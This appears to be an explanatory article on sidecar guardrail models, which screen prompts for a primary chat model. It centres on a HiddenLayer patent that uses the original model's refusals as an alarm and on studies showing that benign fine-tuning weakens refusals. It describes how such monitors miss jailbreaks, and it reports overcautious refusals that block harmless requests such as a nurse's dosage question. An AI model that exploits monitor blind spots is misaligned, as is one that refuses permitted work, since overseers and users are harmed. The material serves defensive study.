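# Sidecar guardrail models: screening the prompts sent to one generative model with a second one

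## What a sidecar guardrail model is

A sidecar guardrail model is a generative AI model that screens prompts meant for another generative model, called the primary model, which answers the user. The sidecar reads the same prompt, and its output determines whether the prompt may pass to the primary model. Operators add a sidecar because a chat model's own refusals are unreliable, and because they can install a second model without changing the first. The two models are often related. A company may have made its primary model by adapting the one that now does the screening, or both may derive from the same earlier model.

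### Making a chat model, and why its refusals fail

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of the field, describes the stages of training a generative model. In pre-training, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and audio over weeks or months. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, including harmful text. Post-training then makes the model useful. People write sample answers and rate the model's output, and the developer adjusts the weights (the numbers that hold what the model has learned) to make well-rated answers more likely. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

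Some customers, such as hospitals or law firms, may then fine-tune the finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples like medical notes or legal drafts. The resulting product runs on weights that differ from the ones the developer tested.

Models trained to refuse harmful requests still answer some of them. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and people keep finding new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer what it was trained to refuse. One crowd-sourced exercise in red teaming, or testing a system by trying to make it fail, produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Chatbots are also more likely to act harmfully in languages that were scarce in their training data. Fine-tuning can remove or alter refusals too, according to *Generative AI model protection using sidecars* (2025), a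 patent of the security company HiddenLayer. Each of these raises a model's harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that it answers as asked. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *Next generation constitutional classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats safeguards inside a model's weights as a first line of defence and external safeguards as a second. External safeguards are part of the system around the model. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A sidecar model is another component of such a system.

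### One prompt through the system

Traffic between the users and the primary model runs through a proxy, a program that can hold, change or drop a message. When a prompt arrives, the proxy sends it to the sidecar model, which may return a written label, a number or a refusal. Ordinary software then checks that output against a rule the operator set beforehand. If the prompt passes, the user gets the primary model's answer. If it fails, the system can send a stock reply, remove the offending part from the prompt, alert an administrator or block the sender's network address.

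OpenAI's *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023), a tutorial for programmers, includes a small working example in which a few lines of code act as the proxy. The assistant may talk only about cats and dogs, and a user writes that they want to talk about horses. The program sends this prompt to gpt-4o-mini twice at the same time, once for an answer and once with an instruction to write either "allowed" or "not_allowed". The second call returns "not_allowed", so the program discards the answer and shows the user a stock sentence about cats and dogs. The tutorial's log shows that the first call had already finished its answer by then. Running both calls together saves waiting time, but it produces some answers that nobody reads. A stricter operator holds the prompt back from the main model until the check is finished.

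The same scheme works for harmful content. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a page of guidance for developers, recommends that a lightweight model such as Claude Haiku 5.5 read the user's input before it enters the main conversation and return a single true-or-false field. Haiku 5.5's own safety classifiers sometimes decline the screening request, so developers should treat a refusal as a "harmful" verdict. In *SelfDefend*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) run their second model concurrently with the first. For a normal prompt, the second model typically writes only "No", meaning that it found nothing harmful, and this short verdict usually arrives before the user would notice a delay.

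### The name

Software engineers used the word "sidecar" before it was applied to guardrail models. In 2015, Kubernetes, a project that runs programs in data centres, published *The Distributed System ToolKit*, a blog post describing "sidecar containers" that extend a main container. A container is a sealed package with a program and what it needs to run. In *Design patterns for container-based distributed systems*, Burns and Oppenheimer give the example of a web server with a helper that collects the server's logs and sends them to storage. Microsoft compares such a helper to a motorcycle sidecar: it attaches to a parent application, and engineers create and retire the two together.

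Several advantages of the sidecar pattern carry over to screening. Separate teams can build the two parts, one helper can serve many main programs, and engineers can upgrade either part alone. Fault tolerance carries over poorly. A web server keeps serving pages if its log helper crashes, but if a sidecar model crashes, the operator must either turn every user away or let prompts through unscreened. Unlike the helper in the original pattern, a screening model also doesn't have to share a machine with the primary model and may run as a separate service.

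Most researchers use other terms. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark, compares 18 "guardrail models", and *guardscope* (2026) classifies dedicated screening models as "guardrails". Wang and colleagues use the term "shadow LLM" (large language model). "Guardrail" varies the most in meaning. OpenAI's tutorial applies it to any check that detects unwanted content, while HiddenLayer's patent also uses it for the refusals that a model learned in training.

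The term "guard model" is narrower and more useful. It means a sidecar model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. The best-known line is Meta's Llama Guard. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025) describes the first version as a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The fourth generation sorts harms into 14 categories.

### Neighbouring safeguards

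Unlike safety training, a sidecar model does not change the primary model's weights. *GuardReasoner* (2025) makes this distinction, and *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) adds that guard models also don't change how the protected model produces answers. An operator who can reach the primary model only over the internet can therefore still add a sidecar model. A harmful prompt then has to get past the sidecar model first and the primary model's own refusals second.

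A filter on answers runs later. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) uses "pre-model guard" for a screen that reads only the prompt and "post-model guard" for one that reads both the prompt and the answer. The same model can do either job. In the paper's tests, Llama Guard 2, reading prompts alone, flagged only 71.6% of the jailbreaks that one automated method had produced against a large Llama 3 model. Some prompts look harmless until the answer is read too. The paper gives an example that Llama Guard 2 passed when it saw only the prompt but flagged when it also saw the answer. However, a post-model guard can't run until the primary model has written the answer.

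Classifiers are named for the text they screen. An input classifier screens only the prompt. An exchange classifier screens the prompt together with the answer as the primary model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaces separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier. To save computation, it also uses a cascade in which a screen that needs little compute checks all traffic, and one that needs more checks only what the first flags.

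Many screens are not generative. DataRobot's *Guard*, a software manual, uses the phrase "sidecar model" for a secondary model that checks prompts, but its example is toxic-bert, a small text classifier that returns a score and cannot write text. Such a model takes little compute to run, but it cannot follow a new written instruction and does not produce refusals that could serve as an alarm. The distinction between generative and non-generative screens is not always clear. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents one guard model that writes its verdict ("safe", "controversial" or "unsafe") and a variant with an added classification layer that scores an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

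A linear probe is a simple classifier that works without a second model. It computes a score from a weighted sum of the primary model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes on the way to its answer. *PGuard* (2026) belongs to the wider group of methods that detect risk from a model's internal representations. A probe adds little work because the primary model computes its activations anyway, but installing one requires access to the model's internals, whereas a sidecar model needs only the text of the prompt.

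### Degrees of lineage

Lineage means how the two models are related by descent. From the closest relation to the most distant:

- **Same weights.** In OpenAI's cats-and-dogs example, gpt-4o-mini screens for gpt-4o-mini, and only the instructions differ.
- **Original and fine-tuned version.** A customer fine-tunes a model, puts the result into service as the primary model, and keeps the original as the sidecar. This is one of the arrangements in HiddenLayer's patent.
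- **Same base model.** Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama-2-7b to detect harmful prompts and set it to screen for Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had made from the same base. The two are siblings with different upbringings.
- **Same family.** Claude Haiku 5.5 screens for a larger Claude model. A family shares a maker and probably much of its training method, but not necessarily any weights.
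- **None.** Wang and colleagues also placed their Llama-based guard in front of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Lineage describes how a guard is related to the chat model it screens for, so the same Llama-based guard is related to a Llama chat model but not to one from another family. Brand names are a poor guide to lineage. NVIDIA's NemotronGuard is derived from Meta's Llama 3.1, according to the model descriptions in *TRACE*, and WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2, is derived from a Mistral model. An operator who runs NemotronGuard beside a Llama 3.1 chat model therefore has a related pair, even though the two models have different brand names.

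### Measuring a screen

In a hypothetical test, a tester runs 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts through a sidecar model that scores each one between 0 and 1. The system flags any prompt that scores above the threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged (of 100) | Miss rate | Harmless prompts flagged (of 1,000) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 20% | 20 | 2% |
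| 0.5 | 90 | 10% | 50 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 95 | 5% | 150 | 15% |

The miss rate is the share of harmful prompts that the screen lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, the screen flags 140 prompts, 50 of them harmless, so more than a third of the alarms are false even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. OpenAI advises a very low threshold against jailbreaks, because one miss can do lasting damage to a business. It tolerates a few misses in its pet assistant, where the worst outcome is that a customer gets the wrong breed of dog.

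AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarizes the trade-off in one number. The curve plots the share of harmful prompts flagged against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Joining the table's points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.96, but about 0.83 of that 0.96 comes from the part of the curve where the false-alarm rate exceeds 15%, which few operators would accept. Two screens with the same AUROC can differ considerably at the thresholds people use. A sidecar model that outputs only an answer or a refusal has no score to compare with a threshold, so a test of it yields one miss rate and one false-alarm rate.

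These figures leave out the primary model. The attack success rate covers the whole system and is the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer. At the threshold of 0.5, ten of the 100 harmful prompts get past the guardrail. If the primary model on its own would answer 30 of the 100, and the two models err independently, about three of the ten will succeed, for an attack success rate of 3%. If all ten are among the 30, the rate is 10%, because the primary model refuses none of the prompts that the guardrail missed. The tendency of two models to err on the same inputs is called error correlation, and it can matter as much as the miss rate.

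A guardrail model seems most likely to share the weaknesses of the model it protects when the two are closely related. OpenAI warns that a language model used as a guardrail has the same vulnerabilities as the model it protects, so one prompt may defeat both. However, a model given a different instruction can still catch many attacks that would otherwise succeed against it. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to screen prompts for GPT-4, the attack success rate fell by 88% on average, to 0.05.

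## Using the original model's refusal as the alarm

HiddenLayer's patent describes a sidecar that doesn't need the special instruction GPT-4 needed to screen prompts for GPT-4. The sidecar is a foundation model (a general-purpose model, in this case with its safety training complete), and the primary model is a company's fine-tuned version of it. The sidecar receives each prompt as an ordinary request, and a refusal counts as the alarm. Because fine-tuning can weaken refusals, the original model may still refuse a request that the fine-tuned version would answer.

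Kenneth Yeung and Jason Martin filed the application for US patent 12,229,265 on August 1, 2024, and the patent office granted it on February 18, 2025.

### The patented design

In *Generative AI model protection using sidecars*, software monitors the sidecar's reply for a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I am unable to assist with that". If none appears, a remediation engine signals the proxy to deliver the primary model's answer. If one does, the user receives either that refusal or a different notice from the proxy. The sidecar may consist of several models, and a refusal from one of them can be enough to withhold the answer.

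The patent shows the sidecar running either in a monitoring environment, on computers separate from the primary model's, or in the model environment, beside the primary model. If an outside security company operates the monitoring environment, every prompt leaves the customer's servers, which a hospital may not be able to accept. Running the sidecar beside the primary model avoids this, but the customer then needs hardware for two large models.

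The patent also covers both a sequential variant, in which the sidecar must clear the prompt first, and a concurrent one, in which the remediation engine stops the primary model's output if the sidecar refuses. Concurrency probably saves less time here than in *SelfDefend*, where the second model clears a normal prompt with the single word "No". An original chat model instead begins a full answer, and the software has to decide how much of it to read before concluding that the model won't refuse.

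Once the alarm sounds, the system can block the prompt, the sender's network address or session, or the hardware address of the device. It can also flag the prompt for quality assurance, or rewrite it and later prompts from the same sender into harmless ones, so that the sender still gets an answer and may not notice the detection. The system can also log the prompts that set off the alarm and use them to train classifiers. This would make the sidecar a cheap source of labels, but any harmless prompt that the original model refuses would enter the training data labeled as malicious.

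In another variant, the primary model is "unaligned", and the sidecar is a model from a different family whose guardrails meet the standards of the organization that uses it.

### What the claims cover

The claims of a patent set its legal scope, while the description explains the invention more widely. Claim 1 does not require the two models to be related. It requires a second generative model that is "different" from the primary model and runs in a separate monitoring environment. A proxy must send the prompt there first, and the prompt may reach the primary model only if the second model's output does not show that its guardrails have been triggered. The fine-tuned pair appears only in narrower claims that depend on the three independent ones:

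| Independent claim | Where the sidecar runs | When the primary model gets the prompt | Claim adding a fine-tuned primary | Claim adding an unrelated, aligned sidecar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate monitoring environment | After the sidecar clears it | 11 | 12 |
| 13 | Anywhere | After the sidecar clears it | 23 | 24 |
| 25 | Anywhere | Without waiting for the sidecar | 27 | 28 |

The claims refer to output indicating that guardrails "have been triggered", and none of the 28 uses the word "refusal". The apology is an example from the description.

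The patent describes the design but reports no experiment. It gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate and does not compare an original model with its fine-tuned descendant, so it does not show how well the design works.

HiddenLayer obtained a second sidecar patent soon afterwards. Patent Leaderboard's *Kenneth Yeung*, a list of that inventor's patents, gives its title as "Multimodal generative AI model protection using sequential sidecars". Patent 12,293,277 has the same two inventors and was granted on May 6, 2025. Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text. The earlier patent had already mentioned prompts containing images or audio, and sidecars made of several models running in sequence.

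### Recognising a refusal in free text

A guard model writes a fixed label, but the original chat model writes prose, and the patent does not explain how software should tell a refusal from an answer. The simplest method is to search for phrases from a list, but the list has to suit the model. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) examined how three model families began their safe replies to 2,000 harmful prompts. Llama 3.1 often began with "I can't" and Qwen with "I'm sorry", while Mistral's most frequent opening was "It's important to note that". A filter that looked for the apology in HiddenLayer's example would work for Qwen but miss many of Llama's refusals. Mistral's opening is hard to use because it could just as easily begin a helpful answer.

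Longer lists catch more refusals but also more ordinary answers. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025), a paper on jailbreaks, prints a list of 42 strings that includes "never", "is not", "dangerous" and "harmful". The list in *TuCo* (2025), which measures how fine-tuning affects individual answers, includes "However," and "Hello!". Suppose a patient asks about two medicines and the model replies, "Never take these together, because the combination is dangerous." A program searching the whole text for the 42 strings would count this good answer as a refusal. Checking only the opening words would avoid many such errors, but it would miss a reply that helps for a paragraph and then declines the rest.

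Software can also look for a refusal before the model writes it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, uses the probability of the first token as a proxy for refusal. Llama-3 8B Instruct begins most of its refusals with "I". Its answers to harmless requests begin in more varied ways, and the most likely first token, "Here", has an average probability of only 0.26. This method is fast and gives operators a score to compare with a threshold. But "I" can also begin a helpful answer, and the method depends on how one particular model tends to begin its refusals.

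Deflections and partial answers are harder to classify, and even a careful human reader may hesitate over them. A model may answer a safer question than the one the user asked, or explain a topic in general terms without the dangerous details. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts replies into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, then merges the four into "refused" and "complied" for part of its analysis. An operator has to make the same division with more at stake. If the operator treats partial compliance as an all-clear, the prompt goes on to a fine-tuned model that may supply the details the original left out. Treating it as an alarm would block many users whose questions only touched on a sensitive subject.

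### Refusals as a detector in tests

A model's refusals can help identify toxic prompts. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) took 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a public dataset, and had a model answer each one 100 times. Each prompt's score was the share of its answers that began with a refusal phrase. Toxic and benign prompts had very different scores. The paper suggests that safety training raises the probability of refusal even for toxic prompts that the model sometimes answers, so sampling many answers can reveal a toxic prompt that a single answer would miss. But generating 100 answers per prompt is far too slow for live traffic, and 200 prompts is a small test.

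Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) came closer to the patent's design in *SafeDream*, a study of jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. They compared their own detector with alarms made by retraining Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to resist attacks, using three different methods. At every turn, the retrained model received the conversation so far, and WildGuard, which can recognise refusals as well as harmful text, checked whether the model had refused. The first refusal counted as the detection.

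On the largest of three benchmarks, these refusal alarms caught 85% to 88% of the attacks, with false-alarm rates of 5.9% to 9.4%. Five guard models caught 52% to 73%, with false-alarm rates of 14.7% to 22.4%. The AUROC was 0.845 to 0.895 for the refusal alarms and 0.650 to 0.818 for the guard models. On average, the refusals came a quarter to two fifths of a turn before the first harmful answer, whereas the guard models raised the alarm after it.

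The comparison favours refusals in several ways. The retrained models read the whole conversation, while the guard models judged each turn separately. WildGuard, when used as a competing guard model, judged the answers, so it could hardly give early warning. Yan and colleagues point out that retrained models naturally raise fewer false alarms because they rarely refuse benign conversations. The alarm in the test is also a hardened version of the protected model, whereas the alarm in HiddenLayer's patent is the original from which the protected model was derived, with the refusals it had on release. An original model without this hardening would probably do worse against these attacks.

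### Refusing and judging harm

Refusing a prompt and judging it harmful usually occur together in a model, but one can occur without the other. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) studied prompts that a model no longer refused because of an attack. A linear probe detected harm in the model's activations as strongly on these prompts as on the ones the model refused. A sidecar that relies on refusals would miss such prompts even though its own activations contained evidence of harm.

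Models also decline many requests that have nothing to do with harm. If a user asks for a summary of an attached file but only the text is sent to the sidecar, the sidecar may reply, "I can't see an attachment," which would set off an alarm that looks for "I can't". *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* has a model predict whether it will refuse a request and, separately, rate the harm from 1 to 5.

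If refusal and judgement can separate, an operator might do better to ask for the judgement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, do this with the primary model itself, so by default the sidecar and the primary have the same weights. They criticise screens that depend on generated text because the decisive word may not appear in a particular answer, and because no list of keywords is ever complete. SelfGrader instead places the prompt inside a grading task and asks for a number. It works as follows:

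1. The model receives the prompt with a list of harm categories and some graded examples, and has to rate how malicious the prompt is, for instance from 0 to 9.
2. The software reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the ten digits as its first token and computes their weighted average, *M*. The model therefore never has to write an explanation.
3. A second request asks how benign the prompt is and gives an average *B* in the same way.
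4. The final score is *M*/2 + (9 − *B*)/2, and the system blocks the prompt if the score exceeds 4.5.

A prompt with *M* = 7 and *B* = 3 scores 6.5, and the system blocks it. In the main experiments the scale has 101 steps, and the software drops the least likely numbers before averaging.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with six kinds of jailbreak. The average attack success rate was 9.98% when the model's own refusals were the only protection, and it fell to 0.11% when SelfGrader used the same model to grade prompts and block attacks first. SelfGrader missed 2.51% of attacks, compared with 24% for GuardReasoner and 70% for Llama Guard when those two read only the prompt. Its false-alarm rate averaged 1.92% over four sets of harmless prompts, but reached 6.3% on one set chosen to sound harmful.

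The graded examples account for most of this. Without them, the miss rate rose to 70% and the attack success rate to 7.32%, not far below the figure for the model's refusals alone. So besides being asked for a grade, the model needs to be shown what the numbers mean. Removing the question about benignness raised the false-alarm rate to 29%.

Results also depend on the model. Vicuna-13B's own defences let 55% of the attacks succeed. Having it grade prompts for itself cut that to 7.45%, but it still let through 55% of the jailbreaks written by people, and nearly half of those obtained a harmful answer. Vicuna could use only a ten-step scale, but the coarser scale probably explains little of the difference, because Llama's miss rate on a ten-step scale was still just 6%, against 18.5% for Vicuna.

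SelfGrader needs access to token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. A refusal alarm can work with text alone.

### Three hard cases

This design can block harmless medical questions. For example, a nurse might ask a hospital's assistant what dose of paracetamol damages an adult's liver. The original model may refuse, because somebody planning self-harm could ask the same question. The sidecar would then block the question, even though the hospital fine-tuned its primary model partly to answer such questions. The design cannot distinguish refusals that fine-tuning removed by accident from those the hospital wanted to remove.

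How often this happens depends on the questions. Llama-3-8B, grading prompts with SelfGrader's general examples, blocked only 0.42% of the medical exam questions in MedQA and 0.67% of the biomedical research questions in PubMedQA. These figures are based on grades rather than refusals, and exam questions seldom sound threatening. A hospital would benefit from running its staff's own questions through the original model before letting that model block anything.

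This alarm misses requests that break only the company's rules. If an insurer forbids its customer assistant to give medical advice and a customer asks which painkiller they can take with a blood thinner, the original model has no reason to refuse. Its refusals follow its developer's policy, so they are the same for the insurer as for a hospital that wants such questions answered.

Zhang and colleagues tested almost exactly this rule. They added medical questions to the list of forbidden categories and gave the model graded examples of them. The share of questions that SelfGrader blocked rose from 0.42% to 94.31% on MedQA and from 0.67% to 92.67% on PubMedQA. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the false alarm rate barely changed, from 1.36% to 1.40%. The company could also put its rule into an instruction for the original model, but it would be relying on the model's ability to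 follow instructions rather than on refusals learned in safety training. HiddenLayer's variant with an unrelated sidecar helps only if somebody has already trained a model that follows the company's standards, which is unlikely for a house rule.

The sidecar can misjudge a prompt whose meaning depends on a system prompt it does not see. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text. For example, a pest-control firm's system prompt might explain that customers will ask about mice and rats. When a customer writes, "What's the quickest way to kill all of them?", the primary model recommends traps, but the sidecar, which receives only the question, may well refuse. The opposite error, letting a harmful prompt through, is more dangerous. "Now do the same for a larger batch" is harmless on its own, but whether it should pass depends on the earlier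 messages.

*SafeDream* shows how much context can matter. When Yan and colleagues replaced the part of their detector that tracks the conversation with one that processed each turn alone, the AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.517, about the level of guessing. They had matched the topics of the harmless and harmful conversations, which makes single turns unusually uninformative, but attackers can also choose innocent-looking turns.

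The obvious remedy is to send the sidecar the system prompt and the earlier turns. This makes every check longer and reveals the operator's instructions to whoever runs the monitoring environment. It may also weaken the alarm. If the system prompt includes an instruction to answer every question about poisons, the original model would receive it too, and both models might then answer a request that the original would have refused without that prompt. An operator could instead quote the system prompt as background and ask the sidecar to grade the user's request in that context, but the alarm would then be a grade instead of a refusal.

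## Why a fine-tuned model answers prompts that its original refuses

HiddenLayer's design is useful only if the original model refuses prompts that its fine-tuned descendant would answer. Three premises support that expectation:

1. The original model refuses most harmful requests, because its developer trained it to.
2. A copy that a company fine-tunes for its own purposes begins to answer some of those requests, even if the company's training data are harmless.
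3. Fine-tuning changes only the copy, so the original refuses as much as it did before.

If all three premises hold, the fine-tuned copy answers some requests that the original refuses, and a system that consults the original can block them. The third is true almost by definition, though a provider can retire the original and leave its customers with only the fine-tuned model. The first holds much better for some models than for others. The second is the least obvious, because a dataset of health tips and summaries contains nothing that would teach a model to help criminals.

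### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two chat models on public datasets, going through each dataset once. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with sample answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains instructions about images. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received a 5.

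| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The same model's starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the team used both before and after training. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, while extra passes through the data did not always do so. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than refusals of other requests.

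In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They made 120 versions with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and the other 18 by training all the weights. Each run used 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets. The team ran every combination of model and dataset with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples.

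Three of the datasets are instruction-style: Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, which contains programming requests. The other two are task-style: GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and MedQA, the medical exam questions also used in the SelfGrader tests. After training, each model answered 288 harmful requests from public benchmarks. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, a deflection (such as a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance or incoherent text. In 98.1% of cases, a second judge from another model family agreed with the first on whether the answer complied.

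Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions, almost all of them trained on instruction-style data. Among the LoRA versions, the rise was this large in all 24 trained on Alpaca, 21 trained on Dolly, 18 trained on Code-Alpaca, three trained on GSM8K (all versions of OLMo-2-13B) and none trained on MedQA. Training all the weights weakened refusals the most. The 18 versions trained this way, all on instruction-style data, ended with harmful compliance between 41% and 84%.

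MedQA is the closest of the five datasets to a hospital's own data, and training on it left refusals nearly intact. A hospital that trains a model on exam-style questions may therefore gain little from keeping the original model as a guard. If it trains on staff requests paired with helpful replies, its data look more like Alpaca. Cao and colleagues leave open why the two styles have different effects. One plausible reason is that the answers in Alpaca start helping at once, so the model learns to start its own answers that way. However, the style of the data doesn't reliably predict the result of a particular run. With the same model and dataset, changing only the seed moved harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A company that retrains its model every month would therefore need to test its refusals each time.

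LoRA seems to delay the loss of refusals more than it prevents it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples. Training all the weights raised harmful compliance from 6.2% to 75.4%, while with LoRA it was 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, harmful compliance under LoRA reached 44.8%. Even when they picked the 100 examples whose effect on the weights conflicted least with safety training, harmful compliance exceeded 50%. Filtering a company's data for unsuitable examples is therefore unlikely to be enough.

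### What changes inside the model

Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget part of its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful might work against its refusals. Measuring the refusal rate cannot show which explanation is correct, because the rate would be the same whether the model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones or can tell them apart but answers anyway.

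Cao and colleagues tried to separate the two with linear probes. They ran each original model on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, recorded its activations at every layer, and trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned versions. This tests whether the fine-tuned model still encodes harmfulness in the way the original did, whereas a newly trained probe might find some other trace of it.

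The team read each model at two positions. Chat software wraps a user's request in a template, a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. At the request's last token, the model has processed everything the user wrote. At the template's last token, it computes the first token of its answer. To compare the positions, the team measured the separation between the two groups of requests as

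*d′* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *s*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average probe scores of the harmful and harmless requests and *s* is the typical spread within a group. Dividing a fine-tuned version's *d′* by the original's gives the share of the separation that survived.

| | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Median separation kept, refusals weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Median separation kept, refusals not weakened | 1.01 | 0.87 |
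| Lowest AUROC in any version | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
| Harmful requests missed at the original threshold, refusals weakened | at most 3% | median 39% |

At the request's last token, the probe worked as well in the fine-tuned versions as in the originals, even in a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. At the template's last token, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones, which had stayed in place. The more a version's compliance with harmful requests had risen, the less separation remained between the two groups at that token (rank correlation −0.87).

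One request in the test asked Llama-3.1-8B for tools that collect email addresses from websites. Requests were scored on a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one. At the request's last token, this one scored 0.90 in the Alpaca version, slightly higher than in the original. At the template's last token, it scored 0.65 in the original but 0.01 in the Alpaca version, which complied. Another request's score at that token fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the Alpaca version still declined it, so the score indicates only how the model tends to respond.

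Fine-tuning should cause some change at the template's last token, because it trains the model on answers and the model computes the first token of each answer there. As a control, the team trained a probe to distinguish long requests from short ones, a difference unrelated to harm. This probe also lost separation at that position, keeping 0.58 where refusals had weakened and 0.72 where they had not, but its loss followed the weakening of refusals much less closely than the loss of harmfulness separation did. Harmfulness separation also fell early in the LoRA runs that ended with weaker refusals. Half of it was gone after 200 training examples, when harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

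These are correlations, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. Guo and colleagues went further by copying activations from a safe model into its fine-tuned version. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the gap between the scores for refusing and complying. But the final layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token, so copying its activations should carry over almost any difference in behaviour. Their repair experiment is more informative. After they fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples, training it on ten safety examples reduced its compliance with harmful requests to 0%. A model that could no longer recognise harmful requests would probably have needed more than ten.

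The same division exists in chat models without further fine-tuning. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The activations for the accepted harmful requests were close to those for other harmful requests at the request's last token, but close to those for accepted harmless requests at the template's last token. The researchers defined a harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the first position, and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

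Zhao and colleagues tested each direction by asking the model whether a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence because "No" is also a typical word of refusal, so the refusal direction would make that answer more likely whether or not the model represented the request as harmful.

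Together these experiments help explain the second premise. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still seems able to recognise a harmful request, but recognising one leads to refusal less reliably than in the original model.

### What the original can and cannot catch

The harmful requests that a fine-tuned model answers mostly do not seem to be ones that the original only just refused. Cao and colleagues tested whether the probe's score in the original model could predict which harmful requests a fine-tuned version would answer. The AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.68 across models, not far from guessing. If the answered requests had been borderline, the original would be unreliable at flagging them.

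Cao and colleagues' results suggest how well an original model would guard its fine-tuned versions, although they did not test this setup. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2 of the 288 harmful requests (0.7%), while the LoRA versions whose refusals had weakened complied with 98 to 170 (34% to 59%). If the guard blocked every request that the original did not comply with, a harmful answer would reach the user only when both models complied. The attack success rate could then not exceed 0.7%, however badly fine-tuning had damaged the primary model.

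The cap is much less useful for Ministral-8B. The original already complied with 70 of the 288 requests, so as many as 24.3% could get through. The most compliant version answered all but 24 requests. Even if all 24 were among the original's 70, both models would comply with the other 46, so at least 46 requests (16%) would get through.

The same arithmetic gives the share of a fine-tuned model's harmful answers that the original would stop. The last column of the table lists this share for the LoRA versions with weakened refusals. It assumes the worst case, in which the fine-tuned model still answers everything the original answered.

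| Chat model | Original complies | Fine-tuned versions comply | Stopped by the original, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 98–99% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 12–48% | 91–98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 87–91% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18–24% | 60–69% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 47–73% |

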